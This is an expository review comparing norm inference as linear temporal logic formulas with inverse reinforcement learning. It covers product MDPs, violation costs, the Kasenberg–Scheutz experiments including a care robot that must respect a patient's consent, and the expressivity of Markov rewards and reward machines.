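# Learning Norms as Logical Rules and Temporal-Logic Formulas, and Whether They Transfer Better than Reward Functions

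## What it means to learn a norm as a formula and carry it to a new task

A norm is a rule about what someone must, may or must not do, which others in the same setting expect them to follow, such as keeping off a wet floor, returning what you borrow or asking before you take. People learn many norms by watching others and being corrected, and researchers in robotics and AI have built agents that learn in the same way. Such an agent can store what it learns as a reward function, a set of numbers that makes the observed behaviour the best choice, or as an explicit rule in a formal language, such as "always: not on a wet cell".

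A learned rule may transfer better than a reward function because "never step on a wet floor" means the same in two buildings, while a numerical reward fitted in one may be wrong in the other. Whether it does depends on how the buildings differ and on machinery outside the rule.

### Decision processes and rewards

Most of this work models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It usually also has a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state or transition. For a delivery robot on a grid of floor cells, the state is the robot's cell, the actions are the four compass moves, and T represents a slippery floor as a chance of sliding sideways. If every step has a reward of −1 and nothing else affects the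 reward, the best behaviour is to take the shortest path.

In general the agent looks for a policy (a way of choosing actions) that maximises the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1 so that later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner receives an MDP without its reward function, plus recordings of someone acting in it, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. For example, if a colleague always walks round the lawn, walking on the grass probably has a negative reward. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) defines "norm inference" as a similar problem that takes the same inputs but outputs a logical statement, chosen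 so that an agent trying to satisfy it would behave roughly as the demonstrator did.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning lies between the two. The learner already knows the task reward and infers only the constraints that the expert obeyed. For example, if a courier who earns more for fast deliveries regularly takes a detour around the school gates at three o'clock, the detour suggests a constraint.

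### Rules written in logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for rules about behaviour over time. Its propositions are statements such as "wet" or "delivered" that are true or false at each moment. LTL formulas combine these propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if … then" (→) and four temporal operators.

| Operator | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p holds always | G ¬wet: never stand on a wet cell |
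| F p | p holds eventually | F delivered: the parcel arrives at some point |
| X p | p holds at the next step | G (opened → X closed): shut the door right after opening it |
| p U q | p holds until q does, and q does come about | ¬eating U served: nobody eats until everyone has food |

Temporal operators can be nested inside one another. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), Littman, Topcu and colleagues write the standard taxi problem as F (p ∧ F q), which means "eventually pick up the passenger, and from there eventually drop the passenger off". Researchers call a formula like this a specification, and it divides whole courses of behaviour into those that satisfy it and those that violate it.

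A proposition has no inner structure, so a rule about Ana's mug doesn't apply to Ben's. First-order rules use predicates and variables, such as "for any object x and person y, if y owns x and has not agreed, do not take x." This one rule covers every mug in the office, including new ones. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses an approach for robots that lies between these two. Each proposition is a predicate with its parameters filled in, such as "the object is at position x", and because the parameters stay fixed within a formula, the logic reduces to ordinary LTL.

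Deontic operators express obligation (O) and permission (P) directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the traditional definitions, in which p is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory (P p = ¬O ¬p) and forbidden when its opposite is obligatory (O ¬p). If you must return a friend's car by noon, keeping it past noon is forbidden. Unlike G p, O p can be true while p is false, because people break obligations.

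A contrary-to-duty obligation arises only when another obligation is breached. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a promise, which you ought to keep, and if you do not, you ought to apologise. Obligations with deadlines need both deontic and temporal operators. *Governing Governance* (2017) contrasts "you should not murder", which has no temporal element, with the duty to submit a paper before the deadline, and describes logics that combine the two kinds of operator for cases like the second.

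In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) argued that LTL, which has no operators for obligation (O) or permission (P), might not be suitable for expressing norms. He tested it on an invented privacy act that forbids collecting personal data without a court order, excuses a breach if the collector destroys the data unread, and forbids collecting medical data unless the collector is permitted to collect personal data. When he translated "permitted" as "eventually happens", a course of action that plainly broke the medical-data rule satisfied the formulas.

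Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation was at fault. They gave three plain LTL formulas that sort every possible run into fully compliant, weakly compliant (a breach that is later repaired) and violating. This works for sorting runs, but such formulas can express a permission only as an exception to a prohibition.

### From a formula to a plan

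A formula does not tell a robot which way to turn. The usual bridge is a construction from the 1990s and 2000s literature on verification, and recent work such as *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) still relies on it. An example from Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, makes the steps concrete. A robot on a small grid must reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door, in that order, without touching lava:

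¬lava U (egg ∧ (¬lava U (pickaxe ∧ (¬lava U door))))

1. **Label the states.** A labelling function L maps each state to the propositions true in it; standing on the egg's cell gives {egg}. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a set of event detectors. A walk across the grid becomes a sequence of labels.
2. **Turn the formula into an automaton.** Standard software translates the formula into a finite machine that reads labels one at a time. Five states suffice here: waiting for the egg, waiting for the pickaxe, waiting for the door, done, and failed. The label "egg" moves the machine from the first state to the second. "Lava" moves it from any waiting state to "failed", and nothing leads out of "done" or "failed".
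3. **Multiply the two.** The states of the product MDP are pairs (s, q), where s is the robot's cell and q the machine's state. An action moves the robot as before, and the machine then reads the label of the new cell. Formally, the probability of going from (s, q) to (s′, q′) is T(s, a, s′) if the machine moves from q to q′ on reading L(s′), and zero otherwise. Fifty cells and five machine states make 250 pairs.
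4. **Plan.** The agent looks for the policy with the highest probability of reaching "done". This is an ordinary planning problem, and any method for MDPs applies.

The third step supplies memory. The pair (s, q) records whether the robot has already visited the egg, which a picture of the grid does not show. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reward for such a task depends on history in the original MDP but only on the current pair in the product, provided the agent has the correct labelling function.

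For rules with no end point, such as "keep returning to the charger for ever", the automaton accepts a run according to which of its states the run visits infinitely often. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses a planner that searches the product for regions where the agent can stay indefinitely while meeting that condition, and maximises the chance of reaching one. Agents that learn by trial and error don't need to build the product. In the work of Cloete and colleagues, the agent keeps track of the current machine state and updates it at every step.

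### What can change, and what has to travel with the formula

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes transfer as experience in one task helping an agent learn a different but related task. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes transfer in this sense from the stricter zero-shot case, in which the agent gets no practice in the new setting. It also distinguishes changes of task, where the reward function differs, from changes of dynamics, where the transition function differs. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds changes in where the agent starts. A finer division is useful for norms because each kind of change tests a different part of the system.

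| What changes | On the wet floor | What G ¬wet then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Puddles and corridors lie elsewhere | A new plan, and a detector that recognises wet cells anywhere |
| Dynamics | Fresh polish makes the robot slide | A new transition model and a new plan |
| Objects | Someone spills milk instead of water | A detector that responds to milk |
| Task | The robot collects waste instead of delivering parcels | A new goal joined to the old norm, and a new plan |
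| Vocabulary | The new building's sensors report "slippery", not "wet" | A translation between the two words |

In an MDP, layout and dynamics are both part of the transition function. They need separate rows because moving the puddles also changes which states are labeled "wet", while polishing the floor doesn't change the labels.

Littman and colleagues give a numerical example of changed dynamics. An agent should reach a goal without entering a bad state, such as a collision with a table. Action a₁ passes through one bad state and then reaches the goal. Action a₂ reaches the goal without entering a bad state with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. Since a₁ always enters a bad state, a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1.

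A reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8, can produce that choice only for some values of p. Being stuck in a bad state forever gives a total discounted penalty of r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r. Up to a common factor, the value of a₁ is 0.8 − r and the value of a₂ is 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr, so a₂ has the higher value only when r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 satisfies this. At p = 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. The formula ¬bad U goal selects a₂ in both cases.

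The reward counts visits to bad states, but the task depends only on whether there was one. With one bit of memory recording whether the agent has already hit something, a reward function can penalize only the first collision. The product MDP provides that bit. So part of the formula's advantage here comes from memory, which a reward learner could also have.

A rule can keep its meaning when the dynamics change, but the agent may still be unable to learn to follow it. The same paper gives the example of G good, "stay in the good state for ever", and an action that keeps the agent there with some unknown probability at each step. The formula holds if that probability is exactly 1, but if it is 0.9999 the agent eventually leaves the good state and the formula fails. No finite number of trials can tell the two cases apart, so in the worst case an agent that has to learn new dynamics cannot find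 a near-optimal policy for the formula in finite time. As a remedy, the paper proposes a variant of LTL whose operators expire at random.

Using a formula in a new task also depends on labels that connect its symbols to the environment. Li and colleagues give "Get the dax, then throw away the blick" as an example of an instruction whose words connect to nothing. They report that nearly all deep reinforcement learning systems built on formal languages use labelling functions handwritten from the simulator's internals. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) likewise finds that much of the literature assumes both a given formula and observable propositions.

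Real detectors make mistakes, so *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) replaces the perfect labelling function with one that outputs a probability for each proposition, computed from sensor readings by Bayes' rule. Even a low error rate matters for an "always" formula such as G ¬wet, because one false alarm permanently puts its automaton into the failed state. If a wetness detector gives a false alarm on 1% of dry cells, independently for each cell, the chance of at least one false alarm on a dry route of 40 cells is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about a third.

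An agent can learn the labelling from experience. Pannacci and colleagues train a network to label images while the agent learns to follow many formulas, using only the formulas and the rewards as supervision. On formulas it had not seen, the agent did nearly as well as one given the true labels. This tested transfer to new tasks with the same dynamics and perception.

### The wet floor, worked through

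Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and a wet cell adds a further penalty c. In the training building, a demonstrator walks from the store room to a desk. The direct route crosses one wet cell. The dry route is 2 steps longer, but the demonstrator takes it every time, so c evidently exceeds 2. The demonstrations fit c = 3, c = 30 and the flat prohibition G ¬wet equally well.

Suppose the dry route in a new building is 10 steps longer. An agent that inferred c = 3 walks through the puddle because 3 is less than 10, while an agent that inferred G ¬wet takes the detour. If the demonstrator was following a prohibition, the first agent has broken it, even though its reward function explained every demonstration perfectly.

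But the demonstrator may have held c = 3, a mild preference that the formula overgeneralises into an absolute ban. If so, the demonstrator would have crossed the puddle in the new building too, and the agent with the formula wastes 7 units of cost on every trip.

If there is no dry route, the robot can satisfy G ¬wet by standing still, but it cannot satisfy G ¬wet ∧ F atDesk. Every policy then has zero probability of success, so maximising that probability cannot distinguish a path through one puddle from a path through twenty. The agent with c = 3 still prefers the drier path. Kasenberg and Scheutz saw this weakness of yes-or-no tests and added a violation cost, which measures how badly a run breaks the formula.

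The formula learner took the good detour in the second building because it could only choose among hard prohibitions, not because the data favoured a prohibition over a large penalty. A reward learner that began by expecting large penalties would have taken the same detour, since any c above 10 is enough. Theorems about IRL show more generally that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Better demonstrations would help both learners, since each detour of k extra steps shows that c exceeds k, and one deliberate crossing refutes the prohibition. But no number of detours can distinguish G ¬wet from a c larger than the number of extra steps in the longest detour.

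The nearest published case is in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), where Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues put a robot on a grid with lava and charging tiles. They ran a standard IRL method on demonstrations of recharging while avoiding lava, and got a reward function that produced the right behaviour with a discount factor of 0.69. When they removed one charging tile and kept the same reward and discount factor, the best path ran through the lava. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) notes more generally that moving a goal or perturbing the transition probabilities can change the task that a fixed reward encodes. The lava grid is a single constructed example of this happening after a small change of layout, so we can't infer from it how often it happens.

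### Three claims for explicit rules

Advocates of explicit rules make three claims for them. The first is that formulas compose. In the lava grid, the robot already had the rule "recharge and avoid lava", and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wanted it to learn another from demonstrations: after stepping in water, dry off before recharging. Joining the two with "and" gives a specification that only behaviour obeying both can satisfy. Adding two reward functions doesn't guarantee this, because the result depends on their relative scales and on the discount factor. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) notes that even more principled ways of combining rewards do not rule out breaking a safety constraint inside one of them. Conjunction can also fail, because rules that are easy to satisfy separately may conflict. If the corridor floods, for example, no behaviour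 can satisfy both "never step on a wet cell" and "answer every alarm within a minute".

The second claim is that people can read and correct a formula. Kasenberg and colleagues value explicit norms for this reason. An office manager who wants an exception for emergencies can replace G ¬wet with G (wet → emergency) and see exactly what has changed. By contrast, the effects of raising c from 3 to 5 depend on every route in the building. Some formulas are harder to read than others. In the lava grid, the learned version of "do not recharge while wet" means that, at every moment, if the robot is on yellow and has ever been on blue, it has not been on blue since it was last on brown. A patient reader can check that rule but can't tell from it what the detector for "blue" responds to.

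The third claim, that formulas still work when the environment changes, has been asserted far more than it has been tested. Kasenberg and Scheutz write that their learned specifications can be used in new problems, but their experiments infer formulas in two small domains and don't test any of them in another. The slip-probability example compares a formula and a reward that people wrote by hand. In the lava grid, the claim that the learned rule is robust rests on an argument about what the rule means, not on a test in the altered grid.

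By the definition of satisfaction, a formula keeps its meaning when the layout or the dynamics change, as long as the labels stay correct. Whether the learner inferred the right formula, and whether an agent can act on it in a new setting, are empirical questions. A fair experiment would give the reward learner and the rule learner the same demonstrations, features and memory, state which norm the demonstrator held, and then change one thing at a time.

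## Inferring temporal-logic norms from behaviour, and the consent test against inverse reinforcement learning

In 2017 Kasenberg and Scheutz posed the problem of inferring norms as linear temporal logic formulas and proposed a method for solving it. A year later, they and Thomas Arnold compared norm inference with inverse reinforcement learning in a small simulation about a patient's consent, and argued from the comparison that norm inference is the more promising way to teach robots moral and social norms. The method works on very small problems. The comparison is weaker than it looks because of the features available to the reward learner.

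### Counting skipped steps

A search for the right formula needs a score for each candidate, and satisfaction alone won't do. Every recording satisfies "always true", and a yes-or-no test cannot tell one wet step from twenty. The violation cost that Kasenberg and Scheutz use instead measures how much of a run one would have to delete before the rest satisfied the formula:

Viol(τ, φ) is the smallest possible value of Σ γᵗ, summed over the steps t deleted from the run τ, such that the remaining sequence satisfies φ.

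With the formula G p ("always p") and a discount factor γ of 0.9, a run in which p is false only at steps 1 and 2 has a cost of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, because both steps must be deleted to repair it. If p is never true, every step must be deleted, and the cost reaches its maximum of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The discount keeps the sum finite, but it also gives later breaches less weight. The same two lapses at steps 10 and 11 would have a cost of only 0.66, and there is no obvious moral reason for the difference.

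Under rules of the form "if this happens, do that", never complying can, oddly, count as hardly worse than complying a moment late, because the repair can delete the event that created the duty. Suppose a robot opens a door at step 3 under the rule G (opened → X closed). If it shuts the door at step 5, one step late, deleting step 4 repairs the run with a penalty of 0.9⁴ = 0.66. If it never shuts the door, the repair with the smallest penalty is to delete step 3, when the door opened, which gives 0.9³ = 0.73.

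Skipping lets the method tolerate some bad data, since one misread step adds at most one skip. But the method treats a sensor fault and a real lapse alike. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, model sensor faults directly. They assume a recording may differ from the truth in up to k propositions and require only that at least one possible true version fit the formula. On corrupted recordings, their method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than earlier learners did, but it needs examples of bad behaviour as well as good.

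*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) also uses the violation cost to plan under conflicting norms. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz use it to infer from behaviour how much weight each of several given norms carries.

### From a cost to a score

To compute the cost for a policy, and not just for one run, Kasenberg and Scheutz enlarge the product MDP, whose states are the pairs (s, q). At every step the agent now makes its ordinary move and also chooses "keep" or "suspend". With "keep", the automaton reads the new label as usual. With "suspend", it ignores the label and stays where it is, and the agent pays 1. A dummy state before the start allows the agent to skip step 0 too. The expected cost V of a policy π then comes from repeating one update until the values settle:

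V(s, q) ← Σₐ π(a | s, q) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · min{1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, δ(q, L(s′)))}

δ(q, L(s′)) is the automaton state that follows q when the automaton reads the label of s′. The first term in the braces is the penalty for suspending, and the second is the penalty for keeping. The minimum is inside the sum over s′ because the agent observes s′ before deciding whether to suspend. Pairs (s, q) from which the formula can no longer be satisfied have a fixed penalty of 1/(1 − γ). Without it, keeping would always appear to carry no penalty.

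For G p, keeping a step where p is false sends the automaton to a failed state it can never leave, for a penalty of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the expected penalty from the healthy state is 5, suspending gives a penalty of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the agent suspends.

A formula explains behaviour only if the behaviour fits it better than random behaviour does. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore score a formula by the demonstrator's cost minus the expected cost of an agent that acts at random. If the random agent makes p true half the time, its expected cost for G p is 5. For the demonstrator with two early lapses, G p scores 1.71 − 5 = −3.29, where lower is better. The formula "always true" has zero cost for both agents, so it scores 0.

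This subtraction makes some norms hard to detect. In a building where a random walker lands on a wet cell once in a hundred steps, the walker's expected cost for G ¬wet is 0.1, so a demonstrator who never touches water scores only −0.1. A norm against something that rarely happens by accident will score close to zero however strictly people follow it, and many serious prohibitions are of this kind.

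Kasenberg and Scheutz score recordings in two ways. Both start by finding the series of keep and suspend choices that gives each recording the lowest total penalty. A dynamic programme finds this series by tracking, at each step, the lowest-penalty way to reach each automaton state.

The state-based score uses only what happened. It adds the cost of the skipped steps to the cost a random agent would incur from the last recorded state onwards, then subtracts the cost a random agent would incur from the start. The paper acknowledges that demonstrators don't start acting at random when the recording stops, but assuming they do avoids crediting a formula with good behaviour that nobody saw.

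The action-based score depends on what the demonstrator was trying to do. It is calculated from a policy that, at each pair (s, q), chooses with equal probability among the actions recorded there, or among all actions if the demonstrator never reached that pair. The score is that policy's expected violation cost minus the random agent's.

The second objective is formula length, counted in symbols, so G p has length 2. Kasenberg and Scheutz do not weight fit against length. Their method returns every Pareto-efficient formula, meaning one for which the search found no rival both shorter and better fitting. The search uses a genetic algorithm with a population of 100 formulas, stored as trees. Over 50 generations, it swaps branches between formulas, changes symbols at random and keeps the better results. Kasenberg and Scheutz considered only formulas that begin with G, and they repeated each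 search 20 times.

### SlimChance and CleaningWorld

SlimChance is a world with two states, good and bad, and two actions, trying and not trying. Trying is the only way to reach the good state, and it works with a probability of 1%. The demonstrator pursues G good, so it tries every time. In three recordings of ten steps each, it reached the good state once.

The state-based search returned the true formula in only 2 of 20 runs. In the other 18 it returned "always false", which had the same length and score as the true formula. The action-based search found G good to be Pareto efficient in all 20 runs. An agent that always tries succeeds twice as often as one that tries at random, and the action-based score reflects this difference even when the recordings contain almost no successes.

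In five of the action-based runs, the search also returned G (good ∨ X good), "good now or at the next step", alongside the true formula, G good. The looser formula fit better, scoring −0.94 against −0.46, because a single visit to the good state satisfies it at two consecutive steps, which roughly doubles the credit. A user who cared more about fit than brevity would have chosen the wrong formula.

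CleaningWorld has 77 states and five actions. A robot vacuums a dirty room on a small battery, and the norm it follows is G ((X vacuum) U roomClean), roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". In practice it has to break off to recharge, and after ten steps one of the five units of dirt is still on the floor. Nothing in this world is random, so the three recordings are identical. The action-based search gave these results:

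| Formula | Symbols | Score | Runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G roomClean | 2 | −72.74 | 20 |
| G F roomClean | 3 | −75.16 | 20 |
| G ((X roomClean) ∨ vacuum) | 5 | −75.65 | 2 |
| G ((X vacuum) U roomClean), the intended norm | 5 | −75.11 | 0 |

The intended norm is not on the list because G F roomClean, "the room is clean again and again", is shorter and fits slightly better. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the simpler formulas arguably describe the behaviour better, since they lead to identical behaviour. That is reasonable for this room, but if the robot also had a mop, the intended norm would still require vacuuming, while G F roomClean would allow either tool.

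An action-based run on CleaningWorld took about nine hours on average, and a state-based run took more than five. Each run evaluates about 5,000 formulas and works through a product MDP for each one. The time for a single update of the costs grows with the square of the number of states, and Kasenberg and Scheutz call the approach intractable for much larger problems. A faster probabilistic search existed by the time of the consent paper, but Kasenberg and colleagues point out that it relies on rules that can be shown true or false within a bounded number of steps.

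Neither world required temporal logic, since a reward for being in the good state, or for a clean room, would produce the right behaviour. The 2017 paper concedes that IRL might easily recover such rewards, and probably faster.

### The consent experiment

To make a case against IRL, the researchers needed a norm that no reward on the given states could capture. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) had already given an example with three states in a row. Two norms together require the robot to continue through the middle state in the direction it was travelling, going right if it came from the left and left if it came from the right. The middle state is the same in both cases, so a reward on these states cannot capture the requirement.

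For any reward on states, actions and transitions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, and no such policy can comply here. Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate at 50%, which is correct for a fixed choice checked along the demonstrator's own path. An agent acting for itself does no better and often does worse. If it always goes right, it takes the wrong turn on every visit to the middle except the first. The best it can do is choose at random with equal probability, which is wrong half the time.

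The 2018 paper moved to a setting with more moral weight. A robot looks after an ailing person and should give care exactly when the person's last signal was consent. In LTL the norm is:

G ((consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven)))

Once the person consents, the robot must give care at every step until they withdraw consent. Once they withdraw it, the robot must give none until they consent again.

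The state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step, whether the person is signalling consent, and whether the person is withdrawing it. The two signals never coincide, so there are six possible states. Each signal has a 10% chance of occurring at each step. In each of 500 trials, a planner given the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A standard IRL algorithm inferred a reward from them, and the resulting policy ran for another 30 episodes of 30 steps. In every trial, the policy took the wrong action on between 30% and 70% of the steps.

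Memoryless policies don't force IRL to fail here, contrary to Kasenberg and colleagues' explanation. The right action depends on the last signal, which the present state usually doesn't contain, but the state does contain the robot's last action. A robot can therefore obey each signal when it arrives and otherwise repeat its last action. This policy never breaks the norm and uses only the present state. A reward of 1 for each action that follows the policy makes it optimal.

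The IRL learner failed because it had one feature per state, so it could learn only how good each of the six states was. In this world, the next state depends only on the robot's action and the random signals, so whichever action leads to better states on average is better in every state. A reward of this kind can only favour "always give care", favour "never give care", or leave the robot indifferent.

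Each fixed habit is wrong about half the time. With 900 steps in a trial, the error rates of 500 such trials would range from roughly 35% to 65% by chance alone, which is close to the range in the paper. The paper's definition of an MDP allows rewards on state-action pairs, and such a reward could have expressed the right behaviour.

Making the robot's attempts to give care sometimes fail is a small change that would turn the consent world into a real test of memory, because the robot's record of the last step would no longer reliably show what the person wanted. The three-state example already has this property, so it is the better argument of the two, but it is only a constructed case and nobody ran a learner on it.

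Kasenberg and colleagues did not run norm inference on the consent world. They say that it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time in practice. The formula has 15 symbols, three times as many as the intended norm in CleaningWorld, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. The violation cost would also be too low for the breaches that matter most. If a robot ignores a refusal for twenty steps, deleting the refusal removes the whole violation, so the violation cost is about the same as for ignoring the refusal for one step.

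### Rewards read as norms

The consent paper argues that norm inference is the safer choice when it is unclear whether the demonstrator follows a norm or only maximises a reward. IRL may fail badly if the demonstrator follows a norm, while norm inference should still do tolerably well if the demonstrator only maximises a reward.

To check the second half, Kasenberg and colleagues built 50 4×4 grids and drew a random reward for each cell from a normal distribution. One move in five went in a wrong direction. An agent that knew the rewards gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. Norm inference, with one proposition for each cell, then searched for formulas, and a planner acted on every Pareto-efficient formula it returned. In many cases the planner earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. The paper shows this in a scatter plot and gives no average shortfall or failure rate.

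The result is less surprising given that an agent with a fixed reward on each cell tends to head for a good cell and stay there. A formula as short as "always in this cell" describes that behaviour well. Rewards that involve trade-offs between several goals would be a harder test.

The wager covers two learners, IRL and norm inference, and two kinds of demonstrator, those driven by rewards and those who follow norms. The paper tested only the mismatched pairings, IRL with norm-following demonstrators and norm inference with reward-driven ones. It assumes without argument that IRL works for reward-driven demonstrators. For norm inference from norm-following demonstrators, it relies on the 2017 results, in which norm inference recovered the intended formula reliably in SlimChance but never in CleaningWorld.

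### "Add consent to the state"

An obvious objection to the consent experiment is that the robot should remember whether it has consent. With that one extra bit in the state, a reward for matching care to consent produces the right behaviour, and IRL can look for that reward in the usual way. Kasenberg and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that anyone who makes it must be assuming one of three things.

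The objector may assume that designers will foresee every fact about the past that could matter. The paper answers that knowing which facts matter to an unknown norm is virtually the same as knowing the norm. This is too strong, because a designer can guess that consent will matter to a care robot without knowing whether the robot needs it to touch the patient, feed them or open the curtains. IRL could then learn from behaviour which of these actions require consent.

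The reply also applies to norm inference, which began with the propositions consentGiven and consentWithdrawn. Someone had to foresee that these would be needed. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having the right propositions, but answer that IRL needs features too. They are right, which is a good reason to give both learners the same propositions.

Or the objector may want the state to hold the robot's whole history. The paper is right that the robot would then never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from anything it had seen, but a state can hold more than one bit without holding the whole past. In the consent world, a memory of the last five observations has 6⁵ = 7,776 possible contents, and about a third of the time it includes no signal (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Remembering only the latest signal takes one bit and is always enough once a signal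 has arrived. A designer could give a robot that kind of memory for every signal with two possible values, without knowing any norms. But each bit doubles the number of states, so twenty signals multiply it by about a million.

The last possibility is that the agent learns what to remember along with the reward. Arnold and colleagues had called this "moral splitting", or separating states that are identical except for some morally relevant history, and had said it would have to come from outside IRL. The 2018 paper adds that norm inference does this, because the automaton for a formula stores only the history needed to evaluate the formula. It also says that other mechanisms, such as recurrent neural networks, might do the same but be somewhat less readable.

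This reply is the strongest, but it narrows the original claim, because a reward learner can also learn a memory. Several have since done so by inferring reward machines, which are reward functions that use a small automaton as memory. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which ordinary IRL did poorly on rewards that depend on history and often earned no reward. The paper's method infers the automaton and the rewards together from demonstrations. On three small grids, one based on the lava-and-charger world of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the resulting agent earned at least as much reward as its noisy demonstrator. The method requires the number of automaton states and the possible reward values in advance.

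For a similar problem, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) proved in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* that a learner can recover a reward machine that leads to the same behaviour as the true one if it knows how an optimal expert acts after every sequence of labels up to a certain length. It is enough for this length to be the number of MDP states times the square of the largest possible number of automaton states.

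That method still needs someone to supply the labels. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removed this requirement. On 4×4 grids, its program inferred both the automaton and which cells share a label, up to a renaming of the parts. This took about an hour for a task of patrolling four rooms in order. The result addresses the complaints about both propositions and memory, but in a very small world and assuming the learner knows exactly how the expert acts after each possible history.

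### No test in a new environment

Neither the 2017 paper nor the 2018 paper measures transfer to a new environment. In the consent world and on the reward grids, each learner acted in the same environment it had learned in.

CleaningWorld suggests what a transfer test might show if the robot moved to a room where dirt keeps coming back. G roomClean counts every moment of dirt as a violation. G F roomClean is satisfied if the robot cleans once a month forever. The intended norm has the robot vacuum whenever there is dirt. The three recordings were not enough to distinguish these rules, and the search returned the first two in every run. The learner may therefore enter the new room with several conflicting rules and no grounds for choosing between them.

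As a remedy, Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that future work could have the learner alter the environment and ask the demonstrator to act in it. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, built a related system for formulas over finite runs. It keeps every candidate formula that agrees with the answers so far, searches for a run on which two candidates disagree, and asks a teacher whether that run is acceptable. With a simulated teacher and up to 5.1 million candidates, it identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every rival candidate. It needed an average of about six questions beyond the initial ten labelled runs.

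Roy and Huang's method built its set of candidates in 8.8 seconds for formulas of seven symbols, while a CleaningWorld search by Kasenberg and Scheutz's program took nine hours, but the two tasks are very different. In Roy and Huang's task, a teacher identifies the runs that break the rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz had only recordings of good behaviour, and their program had to evaluate a policy in a product MDP for every formula it considered.

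## What reward functions can express, and when learned rewards carry over

The reward learner in the consent experiment could assign only one number to each state, so its failure shows little about rewards in general. A reward function with some memory can express much of what a formula can. There are also theorems about when a reward learned in one environment will work in another.

### Norms that a plain reward cannot express

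In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a memoryless (Markov) reward can express. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if it makes those policies, and no others, optimal. They proved that for some tasks no such Markov reward exists.

One of their examples is a grid on which the agent must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. A norm of keeping to one side of a corridor all the way, left or right, has the same structure. Suppose the state records how far along the corridor the robot is, but not which side it used last. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, then left and right are both optimal choices at every point, so a robot that zigzags is also optimal, even though it breaks the norm. LTL can express the norm as G left ∨ G right.

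Tasks that rewards cannot express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, rewards could not express all of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

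Another of their theorems covers several environments. A task can be expressible in each environment separately even though no single reward expresses it in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will work may be unable to write the reward. But the theorem assumes the same list of acceptable policies in every environment. A norm such as G ¬wet allows different routes in different buildings, so the theorem doesn't directly compare rewards with formulas.

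### Reward machines

Giving the reward a memory solves the corridor problem. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a finite set of machine states with two functions. One maps the current machine state and the currently true propositions to the next machine state. The other assigns a reward function to each machine state.

In their example, a robot must pick up coffee and deliver it to the office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up coffee. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. Reaching the office earns nothing in u₀, but in u₁ it earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. A reward based only on the robot's position could not express this difference. The agent plans over pairs of environment and machine states, as it does with the product MDP for a formula.

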